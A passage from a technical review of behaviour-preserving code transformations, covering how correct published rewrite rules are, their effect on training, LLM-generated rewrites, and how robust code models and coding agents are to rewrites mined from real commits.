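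Pei and colleagues also tested function naming on five types of rewrite that SymC wasn't trained on and its proof doesn't cover. The table gives F1 (%) before and after each rewrite. The starting scores differ because each rewrite applies to a different set of functions.

| Rewrite | SymC | CodeLlama | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | 38.9 → 37.5 | 46.1 → 42.6 | 35.6 → 35.1 |
| Exchanged for-loops and while-loops | 37.3 → 35.7 | 41.4 → 39.9 | 31.0 → 30.8 |
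| Reversed true and false | 42.1 → 41.2 | 36.0 → 44.7 | 32.9 → 32.3 |
| Added an unused statement | 34.7 → 34.2 | 42.9 → 42.8 | 31.6 → 30.9 |
| Exchanged switch and if | 37.2 → 37.2 | 43.0 → 42.9 | 32.6 → 33.2 |

The SymC paper reports that SymC generalises better to unseen transformations than GPT-4, a model from 2023. SymC scored higher on the transformed code, but it also scored higher before the transformations. Its score fell by 0.9 points on average and GPT-4's by 0.3, so the table provides no evidence that invariance to reordering carries over to other transformations.

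SymC did better on adversarial rewrites. Pei and colleagues tested the models on variants from Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack, which uses renaming, dead code and loop unrolling among other changes. The variants changed 26% of SymC's predictions and 47% to 51% of those of three pretrained models. SymC's F1 fell by 5.4 points, compared with 7.6 to 11.9 for the others. The attack targeted a different network, which reads programs token by token, so an attack aimed at SymC itself would probably do more damage.

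Extending the guarantee would take new work for each kind of rewrite. Renaming fits the same mathematics, but inserting or deleting dead code does not. For changes as complicated as a compiler's optimisations, Pei and colleagues say it is unclear how to describe them as a mathematical group. Their work also does not cover models that write code.

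## Whether the transformations are correct and resemble real code changes

Training on variants teaches a model equivalence only if the variants are equivalent to the originals. Most researchers who reuse someone else's transformation software assume this without checking.

### How 23 of 39 rules failed a manual check

In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen checked whether published transformations are correct. They found 94 different transformations in 28 publications. They then tested 39 that work on single C or C++ functions, taken from four public collections, including Risse and Böhme's. They applied each transformation to functions from FFmpeg and QEMU and read up to 20 of its results. They rejected a transformation if any of those results was wrong, and 23 of the 39 failed.

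The 59% figure is the proportion of rules, not the proportion of transformed functions that are wrong. A rejected rule may work nearly all the time. A faulty rule can also pass. If a rule breaks 5% of functions, it has a $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, chance of producing 20 correct results in a row.

One faulty rule moves a variable's declaration into the loop that uses it. Consider a function with two loops:

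```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) total += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
```

The rule changes the first loop and forgets the second:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) total += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
```

The second loop now refers to a variable that doesn't exist there. The compiler would normally report an error, but researchers often transform functions that have been taken out of the projects they belong to and already don't compile on their own. If the file has a global variable called `i`, the code compiles and the second loop overwrites that variable.

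Another error came from RoPGen, a tool for authorship attribution, whose renaming rule didn't account for the assembly code in some of the C functions. If a rule renames `total` in the C code but not in the assembly, the two parts no longer refer to the same variable. Hort and colleagues suggest that the tools' developers missed such cases because they had worked with other datasets.

The 16 rules that passed are fairly mild. Only four apply to every function in the test set, and they change whitespace, comments or dead code. Two others apply to just three of the 2,732 functions.

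### What a wrong rule does to training

In supervised training, a faulty rule produces false labels, as when a broken copy of a correct function keeps the label "correct".

The harm from wrong labels depends on the model and the task. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding* (2023) found that wrong labels harmed small networks trained from scratch, while large pretrained ones lost only 1% to 2% accuracy when half the labels were wrong at random. But the task, Java250, has 250 possible answers, so the right label was still far more common than any particular wrong one. A bug detector has only two possible answers, so it would have nothing to learn from if half its labels were wrong at random. Errors that depended on the true label did more damage than random ones. A faulty transformation rule makes errors of this kind, because it breaks correct functions much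 more often than it repairs buggy ones.

In contrastive learning, an incorrect transformation produces a false positive pair. Suppose a rule for swapping operands forgets to reverse the comparison, so `i < n` in `sum` becomes `n < i`. The loop never runs and the function always returns 0. In the earlier InfoNCE example, a correct variant with a similarity of 0.9 gave a loss of 0.02. If the encoder rightly gives the broken version a similarity of only 0.5, the loss is 0.70, and training increases the similarity. Ding and colleagues train on injected bugs as negatives, and one such bug replaces `<` with `>`, which has the same effect here. The same change could then appear as a positive in one pair and a negative in another.

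Incorrect transformation rules also distort tests. If a rewrite introduces a bug and a detector changes its answer because of it, the detector is right, but the test counts the change as a robustness failure.

### Voting over correct variants

Hort and colleagues used their 16 remaining rules to create variants of each test function, not for training. They tested whether a detector would do better if they also ran it on these variants and combined the answers. The table gives accuracy (%) for two detectors that other researchers had already fine-tuned.

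| Basis of the prediction | VulBERTa | PLBart |
|---|---|---|
| Original function only | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| Majority vote, ties count as safe | 51.4 | 48.1 |
| Average of the probabilities | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| Weighted probabilities | 52.1 | 59.2 |

Every combination did worse than the original function alone. Averaging the two detectors' predictions on original functions gave 62.5%, and adding the variants lowered that to 52.1%. About 54% of the functions are safe, so several of these ensembles did worse than a detector that labels every function safe.

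Voting helps only when the individual votes are better than chance, and here the transformations changed 49% of the predictions. That figure is oddly high, given that Risse and Böhme used the same dataset and some of the same rules and found average losses of about two points for these two detectors. Perhaps the transformed functions reached the models in a different format. Wang and colleagues' test-time augmentation did help in their experiments, so the failure here doesn't show that the idea fails in general.

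### Stricter conditions

Careful engineering can avoid most of these errors. Xu, Deng and colleagues wrote 51 rules for *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, each with explicit preconditions, and applied all of them together to contest programs. Every variant compiled if its original did. They then ran 1,165 programs and their variants on 5,282 inputs in total and found no differences in exit status, printed output or files written. They generated only six inputs per program, so rare errors could remain. For Java methods taken from larger projects, they could check only that the code still parsed.

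Whole repositories are harder to transform correctly. Mahmud and colleagues point out that one variant of a repository contains thousands of edits, so even the rare cases where a rule fails will occur. In Python, `a + b` and `b + a` give the same result for numbers but not for strings, and the types are seldom declared in the code. Their software infers the types and leaves the expression unchanged if it can't. Even adding dead code can change a program's behavior, because a Python function can list its own local variables, and that list would include any variable the dead code introduced.

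This caution limits what the rules can do. Their renaming rule skips parameters, loop variables and any variable the function assigns more than once, so it probably has nothing to rename in a Python version of `sum`.

### Auto-SPT: rewrites designed by a language model

Writing transformation rules by hand is slow, and hand-written collections tend to contain the same few kinds. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 language model, to propose new transformations. They prompted the model with five Python programs and a list of the transformations it had already proposed, and asked for a different one that would apply to all five. Repeating this produced 20 new kinds, such as "Circular Buffer State Threading with Modular Iteration".

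The model then wrote 20 candidate programs to carry out each transformation. Hooda and colleagues ran the candidates on 1,000 programs that came with unit tests and kept the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(t) = \operatorname{average}_{x}\,\big[\,c_t(x)\, d_t(x)\,\big]$$

Here $c_t(x)$ is 1 if program $x$ still passes its tests after candidate $t$ has rewritten it, and 0 if it doesn't. $d_t(x)$ is the distance between the original and rewritten versions according to a clone detector, from 0 for a clear clone to 1 for unrelated programs. The score increases with both correctness and distance, so a candidate that works on 40% of programs with a distance of 0.9 scores 0.36, while one that works on 90% with a distance of 0.3 scores only 0.27.

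The finished transformations are ordinary programs that anyone can run on any amount of code without the language model. Hooda and colleagues put the cost of producing all 20 at under $50.

The results suggest that the selected rules break programs quite often. The number of programs that a rule changed and left passing their tests ranged from 11 to 840 out of 1,000. The counts for all 20 rules give an average of 6.6 working rules per program. Yet Hooda and colleagues also state that at least nine rules apply to every program, meaning that they change its text. If both figures are right, at least a quarter of the rewrites failed the tests. Their search for difficult variants runs the tests after every step and discards failures, but anyone who used the rules without that filter would get many broken programs. As with SemRep, the filter also misses any errors that the tests don't catch.

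To measure diversity, they define the diameter $D(T)$ of a set of rules as the largest distance between any two versions of a program that the rules can reach in a fixed number of steps. The diversity is

$$\Delta = \frac{D(T)}{\mathbb{E}_{t \in T}\, D(T \setminus t)}$$

where $T \setminus t$ is the set without rule $t$. If the full set has a diameter of 0.9 and removing a rule reduces it to 0.6 on average, the diversity is 1.5. A value near 1 means that the rules largely duplicate one another. With several implementations of four familiar kinds (renaming, loop conversion and two rewrites of conditions), going from 12 to 16 rules added almost nothing, while the new kinds remained diverse at 20.

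The next table shows the average distance that a ten-step search achieved against two clone detectors. EmbeddingGemma is a 2025 encoder from Google.

| Rewrites available to the search | CodeBERT | EmbeddingGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Four familiar kinds, written by hand | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| The same four, written by Gemini | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| The same four, five versions of each | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Twenty new kinds | 0.95 | 0.80 |

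New kinds of rewrite made far more difference than new implementations of old kinds. Training CodeBERT on Gemini's versions of the four familiar kinds protected it against both implementations of those kinds but helped only slightly against the 20 new kinds. This agrees with Risse and Böhme's finding that protection transfers poorly between kinds. No detector in the study was trained on the new kinds, so their value for training is unknown.

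### What developers consider natural

Few programmers would pass a program's state through a circular buffer for no reason, so a model that is robust to this transformation may still fail on the changes programmers do make.

Human judgements of more ordinary rewrites are mixed. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) interviewed four senior developers to define "natural", then had five developers judge each of 1,098 rewrites of real buggy programs. At least four of the five called the rewrite natural in 58% of cases and unnatural in about 20%. In the remaining cases, fewer than four agreed.

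Rewrites of whole statements were judged unnatural most often, in 62% of cases. In one example, a rule swapped the branches of an if-statement with an else-if chain, which nested the chain inside the first branch. Four of five developers found the result harder to read. InvPT also trains on branch swapping. Mahmud and colleagues avoid this case by skipping any if-statement whose else-branch is another if.

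Unnatural rewrites caused 24.6% of the changes in the output of seven program-repair models, only slightly more than their share of all rewrites. Natural rewrites alone changed the outcome for 9% to 29% of the bugs. The models predate 2025 and their scores are outdated, but the result gives reason to doubt that models fail on synthetic rewrites merely because they look strange.

### Changes mined from real development

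A rewrite can look natural even if developers don't often make it. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the history of real projects, where an agent could find a security flaw in one version of a program and miss it in the next, although the flaw was still there. In the networking library Mongoose, the agent found the flaw before developers moved two function calls into a small helper function, but afterwards it followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

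Zhu and colleagues had a language model describe the changes in 2,047 C and C++ commits (saved revisions of a project). They grouped the descriptions into 48 types, leaving out changes that only rename things, and tested the 21 most common, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, replacing a chain of conditions with a lookup table, and moving a calculation out of a loop. The same model applied each type to complete codebases. It then had to rebuild the software, pass the project's own tests and confirm that an input known to trigger a flaw in the original code still triggered it.

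These checks are needed because several of the transformation types don't strictly preserve behaviour. Adding a runtime check before a memory operation, for instance, changes what the program does when that check fails, and could remove the flaw the agent is supposed to find.

The agents had to produce an input that crashed the program. Across six combinations of model and agent software, average success fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% after a mined change. Zhu and colleagues also tested the strongest combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, on six standard synthetic rewrites.

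| Code given to GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3 |
| Mined changes, average of 21 | 36.8 |
| Synthetic rewrites, average of 6 | 49.7 |
| Reformatting | 66.7 |
| If-else to switch | 65.0 |
| Removing comments | 58.3 |
| Inserting dead code | 53.3 |
| Loops to recursion | 31.6 |
| Renaming identifiers | 23.3 |

The six synthetic rewrites varied widely in their effects. Four had little effect, but renaming did more damage than any of the 21 mined changes, and turning loops into recursion did more than the mined average. A different choice of six synthetic rewrites could have reversed the comparison between the averages.

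The advantage of mined changes is clearer when the agent may first rewrite the code to make it easier to analyse. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told which transformation had been applied, it recovered 25.9 points on synthetic rewrites but only 3.5 on mined ones. It can replace confusing names with sensible ones, but it has no obvious way to tell which helper functions are new. A gap of 19.8 points between original and transformed code also remained with four times the usual budget.

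The mined changes may be hard for reasons other than their realism. Many of them spread related code over several functions or files, which could be difficult for an agent whether or not the code looked natural. When Zhu and colleagues reversed four of the changes, for example by copying shared functions back to every place that used them, success also fell. The figures for single changes come from small samples, so the ranking among the 21 changes is uncertain.

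### Standard rewrites and recent agents

Mahmud and colleagues found much smaller effects when coding agents fixed issues in repositories, with a drop of at most 6.7 points. Each repository variant combined three of their 14 standard rewrites and altered roughly 7% of the lines. They ran every agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants, so that they wouldn't mistake ordinary variation between runs for a lack of robustness.

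Three of the 26 issues in that test set accounted for about two thirds of the largest drop, which was for Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple agent program. In one run that Mahmud and colleagues examined, the agent searched the repository for a word from the issue description and got lost among unused strings containing it, which the software had inserted as decoys. Other agents noticed that the code looked odd, and this happened so often that the researchers had to limit the number of decoys. One agent found the rewrites in the project's history and undid them all before making its final changes.

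The rewrites also made successful runs more expensive, by up to 22.9%. A test that counts only solved issues would miss this.

On simpler tasks, the newest models can be almost unaffected by behaviour-preserving rewrites. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) had three agents locate faults in programs without running them. They found 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults in the original programs and 96.7% to 99.9% in the rewritten ones. Neither renaming nor adding enough distracting code to make programs five times as long had a clear effect. But because the scores are so close to 100%, the test can't show much about harder problems.

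### Choosing transformations for training

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Mahmud and colleagues trained a model on transformed code, so their results show where current agents fail but not what would fix those failures. The results suggest that the usual training rewrites don't match those failures well. Dead code, reformatting and swapped conditions are easy to generate but do limited harm to strong agents' performance. Moving code between functions does a lot of harm and is rare in the training sets described so far, although Risse and Böhme included two such rewrites. Since mixtures of rewrites protect better than single ones, adding this kind of restructuring to the mixture seems more promising than adding another way to rename variables, except for misleading names, which still deserve a place.

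More realistic transformations have weaker guarantees of correctness. A general argument can show that a rule for swapping two operands preserves behaviour, but when a language model reorganises a codebase, the only evidence is that the tests pass. This may be acceptable for labelled data, because a transformed copy only needs to keep its label. Replaying the crashing input confirms that a vulnerable program is still vulnerable, but no similar check can confirm that a safe program is still safe, and Qi and colleagues' results show the danger of transforming only the vulnerable class. Contrastive pretraining has no labels, so it needs the original and transformed programs to be equivalent.

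Zhu and colleagues argue that data augmentation doesn't work, because models have already seen huge numbers of real commits in pretraining and still handle them badly. The argument is weak, because ordinary pretraining doesn't label which versions of a program share the same flaw. Training an agent on verified pairs of commits, then testing it on kinds of change left out of the training, would give stronger evidence.
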